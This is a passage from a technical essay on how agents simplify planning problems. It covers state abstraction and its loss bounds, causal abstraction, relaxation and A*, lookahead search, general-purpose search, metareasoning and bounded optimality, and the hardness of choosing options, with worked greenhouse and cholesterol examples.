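A price on hours accounts only for competition over hours. Suppose treating greenhouse 1 drives pests into greenhouse 2, where they cause a loss of 4 unless the crew treats that greenhouse too. With 3 hours available, any price between 3 and 4 still leads the crew to treat greenhouses 1 and 3, and the separate calculations give a total gain of 13. The true gain is 9, which is less than the 10 from treating greenhouses 2 and 3.

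The owner can correct the accounts by planning greenhouses 1 and 2 together as one part, which is manageable when only a few parts affect each other. The lowest bound then falls from 13 to 11.5, but no price leads the owner to the best plan. Treating greenhouse 1 is worth more when the crew also treats greenhouse 2, and vice versa, so as the price rises past 3.75, the owner switches from treating all three greenhouses to treating only greenhouse 3. Demand therefore drops from 5 hours to 1, and is not 3 hours at any price.

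## Simplified models and relaxed problems

If many greenhouses affect each other, the owner can't plan for small groups of them separately, but can still solve an easier version of the whole problem and use the answer in the real one. The easier version might be an abstraction, which treats different detailed states as the same, or a relaxation, which ignores some of the constraints.

### Merging states

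The simplest abstraction of an MDP is state aggregation, which puts each detailed state into a group. Each group becomes one state in a smaller MDP, and its rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages over its members. The agent solves the smaller MDP and then, in each detailed state, takes the action that is best for that state's group.

Sometimes merging states loses nothing. If ten identical greenhouses share a crew, and each affects all the others equally, the owner only needs to know how many are in each of the 4 states, not which ones. If the owner also describes actions by number, such as "run the fan in two of the hot greenhouses with healthy crops", the 1,048,576 joint states reduce to 286.

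Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) compared five rules for deciding which states to merge, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises the results. An action's value in a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from taking that action there and then following a given policy. Its optimal value is that sum when the agent acts optimally afterwards.

| The agent merges states that have the same | Is the best plan for the merged model always best in the original? |
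| --- | --- |
| Rewards and probabilities of moving to each group, for every action | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Yes |
| Optimal action values | Yes |
| Best action, with the same value | Yes |
| Best action | No |

The last rule fails because states with the same best action can differ in value. Suppose the owner can plant tomatoes, whose seeds cost 1, or beans, which need no new seeds. Once either crop is ripe, the best action is to pick it, which earns 10 for tomatoes and 2 for beans. An owner who merges the two ripe states and weights them equally values both at 6. Planting tomatoes then seems to be worth 6 − 1 = 5 and planting beans 6, so the owner plants beans and earns 2 instead of 9.

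Looser rules let the agent merge more states. In an example from Walsh and colleagues, each state in a grid also includes a colour and a counter. Changing the colour carries a larger penalty for some colours than for others, but the best policy never changes it. Under the rule based on all optimal action values, the agent can ignore only the counter, while under the rule based on the best action and its value, it can ignore both the counter and the colour. With ten colours and ten counter values, the first rule reduces the number of states by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100.

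An agent normally learns the optimal values by solving the original problem, after which it no longer needs the merged one. Only the rule based on rewards and transition probabilities avoids this difficulty. Walsh and colleagues argue that the effort can still be worthwhile if the agent will face many similar problems. Their agent solves a few of these in full, notes which features mattered in any of them, and ignores the other features from then on. If it solves too few, it may ignore a feature that matters in a rare case.

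### How much merging can lose

Exact matches between states are rare outside problems with a lot of symmetry. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) generated a random MDP with 100 states and found no two with identical optimal action values. They therefore studied what happens when an agent merges states that are only similar, in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent merges states only if their optimal values differ by at most ε for every action. Abel and colleagues prove that its policy then loses at most

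2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy, whatever state it starts in. Averaging over a group changes an action's value by at most ε. Similar errors in the values of later states add to this, discounted by γ at each step, so the merged model's action values are wrong by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). When the agent compares two actions, it may overestimate the worse one and underestimate the better one by this amount, so a single choice loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). It may lose that much at every step, which brings in a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

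With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the action values are wrong by at most 0.2, a single choice loses at most 0.4, and the whole policy loses at most 8. No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so a difference of only 0.01 between merged states allows a loss of up to 40% of the maximum. At ε = 0.025, the bound on the policy's loss reaches 20, so it no longer rules out any loss.

The agent can instead compare rewards and transition probabilities, which doesn't require solving the problem first, but the guarantee is much weaker. The bound in the same paper then also grows with the number of detailed states. For 100 states, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, it is about 15,200. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) tightens this bound by counting merged states instead of detailed ones and removing a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With ten merged states the bound is about 76, still well above the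 maximum of 20.

These bounds cover the worst case, and the losses in known examples can be far smaller. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* gives an example with two similar states. In the first, action A achieves nothing and action B earns 0.01 at every step. In the second, A has a 1% chance at each step of reaching a third state that earns 1 at every step from then on, and B earns nothing. If the agent merges the first two states with equal weights and γ is 0.95, A seems to be worth about 1.83 and B 0.1. An agent in the first state will therefore choose A forever and earn nothing. This is the worst possible choice there, but it loses only 0.2, the discounted total that B would have earned.

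Researchers have also tightened bounds on how far merging states distorts the values themselves. An earlier bound contains the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 40 when γ is 0.95. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) criticises that bound and uses a different measure of similarity to prove one without the factor.

In experiments, Abel and colleagues found that agents could often merge many states with little loss of value. On two of five small problems, the merged model had fewer states and its policy kept all or nearly all of its value as ε rose. In a taxi problem, the policy kept its full value until ε was about 0.02, then got much worse, because merging had removed information needed to complete a trip, and incomplete trips earn nothing. In the random MDP, which has many nearly optimal policies, the value fell gradually. Abel and colleagues solved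 each MDP before merging its states, so the experiments show how much merging is possible, but not how much computation it would save an agent.

An agent could instead adjust its groups as it learns. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) also bounds the loss in terms of optimal values that the agent doesn't know. Its algorithm therefore estimates the loss, and splits some groups and merges others to reduce it.

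### Intervening on a coarse variable

A coarse model may predict well from observations but still be useless for choosing actions, because the agent needs to know what happens under do(a). *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) illustrates this with cholesterol. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested diets that changed it, but some studies found that raising it increased heart disease and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL. The current consensus is that LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, so "raise total cholesterol by 10" could describe interventions with opposite effects.

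Rubenstein and colleagues give a condition under which a coarse causal model is consistent with a detailed one. Let τ turn each detailed state X into a coarse state Y, and let ω turn each detailed intervention i into a coarse one. The condition is that

P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i)))

for every detailed intervention i on a chosen list. An agent can then work out the detailed effects and summarise them, or use the coarse model from the start, and get the same prediction. If two detailed interventions count as the same coarse one, they must have the same effects on all the coarse variables. There must also be some way of carrying out each coarse intervention in detail, and combining interventions must work the same way at both levels. When these conditions hold, one can predict the temperature and pressure of a heated gas without following its molecules.

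A simplified model's error depends on which interventions are allowed. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) notes that if doctors prescribe only a few diets, all with similar effects on LDL and HDL, a model that uses total cholesterol may have only a small error, but the error is larger if any diet is allowed. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls Rubenstein's condition perhaps the weakest in the literature, and describes a stronger version that has to cover every way of setting the coarse variables. An agent choosing between three diets doesn't need the stronger version, as long as the coarse model is right about those three.

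Otherwise the agent has to specify how it will carry out the coarse intervention. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, do this with a probability distribution over the components. In a linear model where the total is a plain sum, the effect of raising it by one unit is

β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₖdₖ

where βⱼ is the effect of one unit of component j, dⱼ is how much that component rises, and the dⱼ add up to 1. Suppose a unit of LDL adds 2 to a patient's risk score and a unit of HDL subtracts 1. Raising the total by one unit then changes the score by 2 if the diet raises only LDL, by −1 if it raises only HDL, and by 0.5 if it raises both equally.

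Tsao and colleagues warn that the agent can't avoid this by waiting until the total happens to reach the desired value and seeing what follows, because it would then be observing the total rather than intervening on it.

They also show that instrumental variables, a common tool for estimating effects from records, can give misleading estimates. An instrumental variable changes the treatment but affects the outcome only through it. For example, a well-known study used people's quarter of birth to estimate how education affects wages. When the treatment is a total, the estimate depends on which components the instrument changes. If an instrument raises LDL by 3 and HDL by 1, the estimated effect per unit of total cholesterol is (2 × 3 − 1 × 1)/4 = 1.25. A doctor who relied on this would reject a diet that raises only HDL, although it would help. The estimate is right for every diet only if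 each component has the same effect per unit. Otherwise, it is right only for diets that change LDL and HDL in the same proportion as the instrument. Tsao and colleagues consider such diets, and their equivalents in other fields, contrived.

A coarse model may not even have a definite direction of causation. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes four variables, where X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂. Suppose a coarse model keeps only the average of the two X variables and the average of the two Y variables. Raising the average X by changing X₁ affects the average Y, but raising it by changing X₂ doesn't. Changing Y₂ also affects the average X, which makes the average Y look like the cause. The paper suggests that many of the coarse variables people discuss in everyday life may have no useful consistency condition.

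Refusing to count actions that contradict the coarse model as interventions protects the model, but can make it of little use to an agent. In an example from *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), an action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol only if heart disease depends on total cholesterol in the same way after the action as before it. No diet can then prove the model wrong, because a diet that changes this dependence doesn't count as an intervention on total cholesterol. But the agent may have to know what a diet does before it can tell whether the model applies to it.

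*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) presents an algorithm that fills in the lost detail according to a rule and builds a coarse model that answers every coarse question consistently under that rule. For total cholesterol, such a model would give a definite answer, but one that depends on the assumed mixture of LDL and HDL.

### Dropping constraints

A relaxed problem can provide a bound on the original problem even when the agent can't carry out the relaxed solution. Suppose an agent wants the shortest path through a maze. If it ignores the walls, the shortest path is a straight line to the goal, which it can't follow. Adding the walls back can't make the shortest path any shorter, so the straight-line distance never overestimates the true distance.

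The search algorithm A* uses such underestimates to decide where to look. For each place n it has reached, it calculates g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the length of the shortest path it has found from the start to n, and h(n) is the straight-line distance from n to the goal. It explores next from the place with the lowest sum, and stops when that place is the goal.

For example, two roads leave the start. One reaches A after 2 km and the other reaches B after 4 km. The straight-line distance to the goal is 3 km from A and 4 km from B. The sums are 2 + 3 = 5 for A and 4 + 4 = 8 for B, so the agent explores A first. The road from A winds for 8 km, so the route through A is 10 km long. B's sum of 8 is lower than 10, so the agent tries B before accepting that route. The road from B is straight, so the agent reaches the goal in 8 km and stops.

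If the agent had overestimated the distance from B to the goal as 7 km, B's sum would have been 11 and the agent would have accepted the 10 km route. Underestimates can't cause this mistake. Until A* reaches the goal by a shortest path, it still has some place on such a path left to explore, and that place's sum is no more than the path's length. Any longer route to the goal has a higher sum, so A* will explore that place before it accepts the longer route.

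How much A* narrows the search depends on how close the relaxed problem is to the real one. If the shortest path has length L, A* explores only places where the distance travelled plus the straight-line distance to the goal is at most L. These places lie inside an ellipse around the start and the goal. A search that works outwards from the start in every direction may cover much of a circle of radius L. The ellipse has about a tenth of the circle's area if the shortest path is 10% longer than the straight line, and more than a fifth if it is twice as long. In a maze full of dead ends near the goal, A* may narrow the search very little.

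Relaxations also give bounds on problems other than mazes. Pricing the crew's hours is a relaxation because it drops the limit on hours, and it never underestimates the best gain. Another relaxation assumes that the agent can see what is hidden. In the fan example, the owner averages −40 a day with a thermometer, so −40 is the most they can average without one. But an agent that chose all its actions using this relaxed model would never pay for a thermometer, because the model assumes that the agent already knows the weather.

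### Looking a few steps ahead

An agent can also simplify a problem by planning only H steps ahead. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) shows how to do this when there are too many states to list. From its current state, the agent simulates each of its k actions C times. It repeats this from each resulting state until it has simulated H steps. It then works backwards, averaging the results for each action and using the highest average as the state's estimated value.

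This takes about (kC)^H simulated steps. With k = 3 actions, C = 10 samples of each and H = 5 steps, that is about 24 million, whether the problem has 4 states or 10²⁰. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states either.

But the work grows exponentially with H. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.9, the agent has to look 44 steps ahead before the remaining rewards are worth less than 0.1 in total. With 3 actions and 10 samples, that takes about 10⁶⁵ simulated steps. The work also grows with the number of actions. The owner of ten greenhouses has 59,049 joint actions, so looking only two steps ahead takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ simulated steps.

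No sampling method can avoid this growth in every case. If there are two actions at each step and only one of the 2^H possible sequences leads to a reward, simulating the others may reveal nothing about which one it is.

The agent can stop looking ahead earlier if it has an estimate of each state's value. If that estimate is wrong by at most δ and the agent calculates the first H steps exactly, its action values are wrong by at most γ^H δ. With γ = 0.9, looking ten steps ahead reduces an error of 1 to at most 0.35. Games such as Go have no discounting, so this argument doesn't guarantee that looking further ahead reduces the error, and the result depends on how good the estimates are. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program that used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate the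 chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo then concentrated its search on the moves that seemed most promising.

Abstraction can also shrink the search tree. Abel and colleagues cite work by Hostetler and colleagues that merges similar states within the tree and bounds the resulting loss.

### General-purpose search

People use these methods on problems they have never faced before. *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes someone whose job over two years included building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and dealing with complaints about a party. It defines general-purpose search as a process that can take any problem from a fairly broad range and return a plan that solves it. The process doesn't have to solve every problem, which would be NP-hard.

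He argues that this process mostly doesn't work by "babble and prune", generating whole plans and throwing out the bad ones. Someone planning a grocery trip starts with the constraint that rules out the most plans. If their calendar is full and there are shops everywhere, they first look for a free hour, then choose a shop near where they will be. Frozen food has to go straight home, so they choose an hour at the end of the day. They never compare complete plans that specify every turn on the route.

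Finding the free hour is a relaxed version of the whole problem, since it ignores everything except time. johnswentworth considers relaxation important because it can produce heuristics (rules of thumb that guide the search) for many different problems. A planner can also apply the same search process to subproblems, such as finding a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco when planning one from Los Angeles to Seattle. It can cache, or store, the solutions to common subproblems so that it doesn't have to solve them again.

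He expects heuristics to depend on the environment more than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time should start with the calendar whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout. Straight-line distance is a useful guide for most road trips, wherever they begin and end. He argues that many constraints, such as physical laws, money and the hours in a day, stay the same across goals. He also suggests that distant parts of the world affect each other mainly through a few summary variables, so many goals depend on controlling those variables. If he is right, an agent can learn a heuristic on one task and use it on many others.

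Relaxation in everyday planning doesn't have the guarantee that A* has. A traveller usually fixes the solution to the relaxed problem first, then tries to fit everything else around it. For example, the cheapest flight may cost 200 but land at night, so the traveller needs a taxi for 90. A flight at 230 and a train at 5 would have cost less overall.

Some constraints are much worse to relax than others. *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* calls a constraint taut if it is hard to satisfy later and slack if it is easy. In its example, a holiday traveller can safely ignore how to get to the airport while planning, but one who waits to buy a ticket until they arrive there on 22 December will probably have to start again. The post therefore recommends solving the hardest part first. If a holiday budget is $1,000 and flights cost $800, choosing a hotel before considering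 the flights is wasted effort.

This advice requires knowing which part is hardest. The post suggests trying simple ideas in an unfamiliar field and looking at why they fail. For example, a weather balloon or a very tall tower could get an object to the edge of space or beyond, but the object would fall back down. Staying in orbit takes a sideways speed of about 32 times the speed of sound, so the planner should work on speed and ignore height for now. A commenter on the post connects this kind of planning with abstraction. Any wake-up time early enough to catch the flight leads to the same later plan, so the traveller can merge all those times into one state, "awake on time".

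Leon Lang, a commenter on the general-purpose search post, objects that people do sometimes babble, meaning that they generate possibilities and try them. Chess players may consider one move after another, and a computer that lists the open shops has to go through a database of all the shops. johnswentworth replies that trying possibilities is fine for a small subproblem, and that most of the effort goes into reducing a large problem to small ones. Subgoals do reduce the amount of search, which supports his reply, as long as the planner can solve the small problems separately.

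Lang also doubts that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, since the planner already has to know which simpler problem to consider. This seems the more serious objection. The planner can drop constraints in exponentially many combinations, and most of the resulting problems are either no easier than the original or too different from it to help. The planner could learn from experience with an environment which constraints are usually slack, but gaining that experience would then be much of the work.

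Other commenters dispute the definitions. Oliver Sourbut argues that johnswentworth has defined search too broadly. For example, inverting a matrix solves a wide range of curve-fitting problems, but Sourbut wouldn't call it search because it never compares proposals. Lucius Bushnaq thinks caching should count as a heuristic, since in both caching and relaxation the planner turns to an easier related problem. johnswentworth had separated caching from heuristics because a stored answer mostly speeds up the search without steering it.

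The post also predicts that trained AI systems will develop general-purpose search. One reason it gives is that training favours compact solutions, and a single search process that works on many problems is more compact than a separate method for each. The argument about relaxation made Ivan Vendrov more inclined to expect such search, but he rejects the argument about compactness. If training strongly favoured compact solutions, he says, one should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Bushnaq answers that a factor of two would already be substantial, and that unused freedom in a network may not correspond to parameters one can delete. Thane Ruthenis adds, and johnswentworth accepts, that agents often face situations they couldn't have memorised a response to, and that if failure is fatal,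 those that can plan for new situations are more likely to survive.

### Which obstacles people notice

These posts rely mostly on examples and introspection. *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on whether people simplify problems before solving them. Participants moved through on-screen mazes to a goal, then reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. In further experiments, the researchers tested participants' memory of the obstacles, or hid the obstacles and recorded which ones they chose to reveal.

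The model scores each simplified maze by how well a plan made in it works in the real maze, minus a penalty for every obstacle it includes. An obstacle is worth including if leaving it out would lead to a bad plan, so the model includes a small obstacle that forces a detour and omits a large one far from any sensible route. Participants tended to notice and remember the obstacles that the model included, and to overlook the others.

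This is good evidence that people's representations of a problem depend on what they need for planning, but it doesn't explain how they find the right simplification. A maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 simplified versions, and scoring all of them would take far more work than solving the original maze once.

Attention seems to partly explain how people simplify planning problems. Da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025), in *How Attention Simplifies Mental Representations for Planning*, found that the location of information in a maze also affected whether people could use it in planning. Participants simplified a maze more easily when the relevant obstacles were all on one side, and the size of this effect varied considerably between people.

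## Deciding how long to think and how to divide the problem

An agent that can merge states, price a shared resource or search towards subgoals has to pick one of these methods and work out the details, such as which states to merge. This also takes computation, so the agent needs a way to decide how much to think and what to think about.

### The regress

In 1971, I. J. Good proposed the obvious remedy, which is to subtract the utility lost by deliberating from the expected utility that the agent maximises. The agent then chooses how much to calculate as well as what to do.

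Suppose the greenhouse owner has to choose a crop, and each hour of analysis reduces the payoff by 1 because it delays planting. The best number of hours depends on what the analysis might show and how likely it is to change the choice. Working that out also delays planting, so the owner should first decide how long to spend on it. This third decision leads to a fourth in the same way.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), point out that deciding which computations to run is often harder than the decision they inform. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes this problem as an MDP whose states are the agent's beliefs and whose actions are to run a computation or to stop and choose. If the owner is considering ten crops, and the analysis of each can be in any of five states, this MDP has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 states. Without any analysis, the owner could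 pick the crop with the highest of ten estimates.

An agent can stop the regress by following a fixed rule at some level without asking whether the rule is the best one. It then has no guarantee that it is thinking for the right amount of time, but a rule that takes little computation may still work well.

### The value of a computation

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald treat each step of a search as an action. The step's expected value is the expected improvement in the agent's final choice minus the utility lost to the time the step takes.

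Suppose the owner expects tomatoes to be worth 10 and beans 9. An hour of analysis has a 20% chance of showing that beans are worth 14. Otherwise it lowers the estimate for beans to 7.75, which keeps the average at 9. The owner will switch to beans only in the first case, gaining 14 − 10 = 4. The hour is therefore worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 before subtracting its cost. The owner should do the analysis if it costs 0.5, and plant tomatoes straight away if it costs 1.

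A computation has value only if its result could change what the agent does. If the analysis could raise the estimate for beans to at most 9.9, it would be worth nothing, however much the owner learned about beans.

This calculation assumes the owner will stop after one computation. The full value of a computation also includes what the agent could gain by continuing optimally afterwards, and calculating that requires solving the MDP over beliefs. *Selecting Computations* (2012) calls the shorter calculation the myopic policy, and explains that it tends to stop too early because changing the agent's mind often takes more than one computation.

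For example, suppose the value of beans depends on the yield and the market price. Studying either one costs 0.1 and is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate of 9 by 1. One study can at best bring beans level with tomatoes, at 10, so its myopic value is 0 and the owner stops. But with probability 1/4, both studies would raise the estimate, bringing it to 11. An owner who does the first study, and the second only if the first raises the estimate, gains 0.25 on average at an average cost of 0.1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.15. An owner who looks only one computation ahead therefore misses an average net gain of 0.1.

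The myopic policy never computes when the best policy would stop. *Selecting Computations* proves this for its model. It holds because a computation that is worth doing when the agent has to stop afterwards is still worth doing when the agent is free to continue.

Russell and Wefald acknowledge that the one-step assumption is false in general. They used it anyway in a program for the board game Othello, which soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips moves that can't affect the result. Both programs scored positions in the same way, but theirs examined significantly fewer of them. The rule suited Othello, but it could do much worse on a problem in which useful discoveries usually take several steps.

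### Choosing a program instead of an action

The Othello match tested a whole program, including the time it spent deciding what to search. Bounded optimality makes this the standard. Russell and Subramanian define a program l as bounded-optimal for a machine M and a set of environments E if

l = the program that maximises V(l, M, E), out of all programs M can run

Here V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs the program in those environments. The agent no longer has to justify each act of deliberation separately. If a program spends too long computing how long to deliberate, it acts late, which lowers V.

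In chess, the ideal rule would have a program search every line of play to the end and return the best move, but Russell and Subramanian suggest that this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so the program would lose on the clock. The best program for a given computer is instead the one with the highest expected score under tournament rules. On a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, such a program must exist because the memory can hold only finitely many programs. However, there are 2 to the power 67,108,864 of them, a number with about 20 million digits, and the definition gives no practical way to find the best one.

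Russell and Subramanian therefore construct optimal programs for a much simpler machine, one that sorts mail by reading addresses. It has several procedures for reading an address, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, at an unpredictable time, the machine has to sort the current letter using the result of the most accurate procedure it has finished, or reject that letter if it has finished none.

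If the machine knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, it should run only the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is uncertain, it may do better by running several in turn. Suppose a quick procedure takes 1 second and is right half the time, a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If an unread letter is worth nothing, either procedure alone sorts 45% of letters correctly (0.9 × 0.5 for the quick one, 0.5 × 0.9 for the slow one). Running the quick one and then the slow one sorts 61% correctly (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9).

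In their simulations, Russell and Subramanian let the machine choose from 40 neural networks with different running times. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew when the times between letters varied more.

### Who finds the best program

In the mail-sorting example, the designers find the best sequence before the machine starts work. Their algorithm takes time of order n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total running time. The machine then uses the result for every letter, so the search time, averaged over all the letters, can become very small.

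This ends the regress for the machine, but its designers still have to solve a maximisation problem. Their time is limited too, so they could ask how long to spend looking for a better program. Finding the best program is easy here because each program is only an ordered list of procedures whose speed and accuracy the designers know. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve over larger classes of programs.

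Learning can replace part of the designers' work. If the machine learns procedures that are each within ε of the best for their running time, and estimates their accuracy to within δ, the resulting program loses at most ε + 2δ with high probability. But this result assumes that the learning takes place outside the agent, and doesn't count it against the agent's time. An agent that learns while it works has to use some of its own time to learn, and its environment may change before it finishes.

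Russell and Subramanian also propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any other program on the original machine. The comparison uses the worst case at each level of complexity and covers all sufficiently complex environments. The same factor must work for all of them, so a program whose machine had to double in speed with every extra greenhouse would fail.

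With this allowance, one program can handle almost any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best result so far. For any deadline of T seconds, one of these programs was designed for a deadline between T and 2T. Running that program and all the earlier ones takes less than 4T seconds, so a machine four times as fast finishes them before the deadline. The deadline doesn't have to be known in advance, but someone still has to supply the best program for each length of time.

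### Paying for computation

A different approach lets the agent use as much computation as it likes but lowers its utility for using more. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018), an agent chooses a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a program. The agent's utility depends on the machine's output and its complexity, which might mean its running time, its memory use or how hard it is to think of.

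In one example, the agent must either say whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime or pass. A correct answer earns 10, passing earns 1, and the agent loses 10 if its program takes more than 2²⁰ steps. A correct but late answer is therefore worth nothing overall, so an agent whose only accurate program is too slow should pass.

Suppose an agent must choose a program to test whether a number is prime. If it knew the number and all its mathematical properties, it would choose a program that immediately prints the right answer. Halpern and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent be uncertain about mathematical facts and about how its programs will behave. It can assign some probability to a number being prime even when it isn't, or to a program finishing sooner than it will.

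Charging for computation can also explain some apparent biases. Suppose an agent has to guess which of two equally likely claims is true. It earns 1 if it is right, and it can read independent reports that are each right 80% of the time and cost 0.1 to read. After the first report, the agent could read a second, and a third if the first two disagree. This would raise its accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, adding 0.096 to its expected earnings, but the extra reports, 1.32 on average, would cost 0.132. The agent therefore does best to believe the first report and stop reading, which looks like giving too much weight to a first impression.

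The same framework puts a value on help with a calculation. Halpern and colleagues imagine a valuable secret number in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the secret, so the usual definition of the value of information gives these digits no value. But an agent that tries one combination a second would need up to about 35,000 years to open the safe without the digits and 12 days with them.

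These examples describe how a well-chosen program would behave but not how the agent finds it, so they leave open who performs the maximisation.

### Paying to depart from a default

Ortega and colleagues replace the choice of a program with a charge on the choice of action. The agent starts with a default policy Q, which gives each action a probability reflecting what the agent already knows. It then chooses new probabilities P to maximise

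F(P) = Σ P(a)U(a) − (1/α) Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a))

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a. The second sum is the relative entropy, which measures how far P is from Q. The number α sets the price of moving away from the default, with a larger α making the move cheaper.

The solution takes only a few lines of algebra. Let Z = Σ Q(a)e^(αU(a)), and define

P*(a) = Q(a)e^(αU(a)) / Z

Taking logarithms gives U(a) = (1/α)[ln Z + ln(P*(a)/Q(a))]. Putting this into F turns it into

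F(P) = (1/α) ln Z − (1/α) Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/P*(a))

The first term doesn't depend on P. The sum in the second term is the relative entropy between P and P*, which is never negative and is zero only when P equals P*, so P* is the best policy.

Suppose tomatoes are worth 10, beans are worth 9, and the default policy chooses each with probability 1/2. With α = 1, the best policy chooses tomatoes with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. This gives F ≈ 9.62, compared with 9.5 for keeping the default and 9.31 for always choosing tomatoes. The best policy's probability of choosing tomatoes approaches 1/2 as α falls towards 0 and 1 as α grows without limit.

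An agent can sample from P* without calculating Z, which would require going through all the actions. It draws an action from Q and accepts it with probability e^(α(U(a) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility the agent could get. If it rejects the action, it draws again. The probability of drawing and accepting an action is proportional to Q(a)e^(αU(a)), so the accepted actions follow P*.

Ortega and colleagues simulated this kind of search over a million policies whose utilities followed the curve x² between 0 and 1, with a uniform default. At α = 100, the search needs about 200 draws on average and gets an average utility of about 0.99. It would do as well with a trillion policies if the proportion of good ones stayed the same.

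The relative-entropy penalty measures how much the agent has narrowed down its choice, which can differ enormously from how much computation the choice took. Suppose a machine has 100 switches and only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings starts it. With a uniform default, choosing that setting for certain has a relative entropy of ln(2¹⁰⁰) ≈ 69, whatever formula determines the setting. The agent can read the setting directly from the formula "every switch on", but if the formula is complicated, there may be no fast method, and drawing random settings would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

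The penalty also leaves out the work of calculating U(a) for each action, which can itself be intractable. A good default keeps the penalty small, but producing that default may have taken a lot of computation. The agent also needs a suitable α, and choosing it well would restart the regress.

### The best way to divide a problem

Dividing a problem is also a computation that an agent has to choose and spend resources on. For example, finding the best order for variable elimination is NP-hard, and Jensen and colleagues report that this holds under every reasonable definition of "best".

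The same is true of dividing a plan over time. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, study options, the subplans that an agent can use as single actions. They ask for the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of passes, and for the k options that reduce the number of passes the most. Both problems are NP-hard, even in deterministic environments.

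The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to decide whether k sets from a list are enough to include every item. For example, suppose five towns each have a route to the coast that goes through a station and then a junction. The first station serves towns 1, 2 and 3, and the second serves towns 3, 4 and 5. Value iteration carries the value of reaching the coast back by one step per pass, so the value takes three passes to reach the towns. Adding an option that runs from a station straight to the coast reduces this to two passes for the towns that the station serves. Deciding whether k options can reduce the number of passes to two for every town is therefore the same as deciding whether k stations can serve every town. Two options are enough in this example, but deciding this in general is NP-complete.

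Solving an MDP with explicitly listed states takes polynomial time, so if P and NP differ, finding the best options for that MDP is harder than solving it without options.

Settling for nearly the best set of options helps in some cases. When nothing happens by chance, Jinnai and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a set larger than the best one by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. When chance is involved, no fast algorithm can guarantee much better than including every candidate option, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Because their algorithms take more computation than solving the MDP itself, Jinnai and colleagues recommend using them to judge faster methods of finding options, not for planning.

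*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates these results and cautions that they apply to value iteration and so cover only part of planning. Counting passes also leaves out the computation needed to predict what each option will do, so a set of options that minimises the number of passes may not minimise an agent's total computation.

### Why an agent might still divide its problems

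An agent can use the same division for many problems. In the earlier example with 10 choices at each of 12 steps, subgoals saved more than 11 days of search. If finding the subgoals took 100 days, the total time saved would exceed that by the ninth problem of that kind. Reuse reduces the search time per problem but doesn't make the search for a division tractable. Jinnai and colleagues prove that finding the best options for a whole distribution of tasks is also NP-hard.

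An agent can also learn a division gradually, or inherit one from a designer or teacher. It then avoids a single large search, and each problem it solves provides some evidence about which subgoals are useful. This works best when the problems stay similar, because the agent doesn't have to keep learning new divisions.

The hardness results also concern finding the best division, or one provably close to it, while an agent needs only a division that saves more work than it takes to find. For example, three unevenly spaced subgoals, with gaps of 2, 3, 3 and 4 steps, would require searching 12,100 paths. That is about three times as many as with even spacing, but far fewer than the 10¹² paths without subgoals. This seems a good reply to the hardness results for environments with obvious places to divide a problem, such as the doors between rooms. Without such places, the agent may search for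 a long time before it learns that no useful division exists.

### How people choose subgoals

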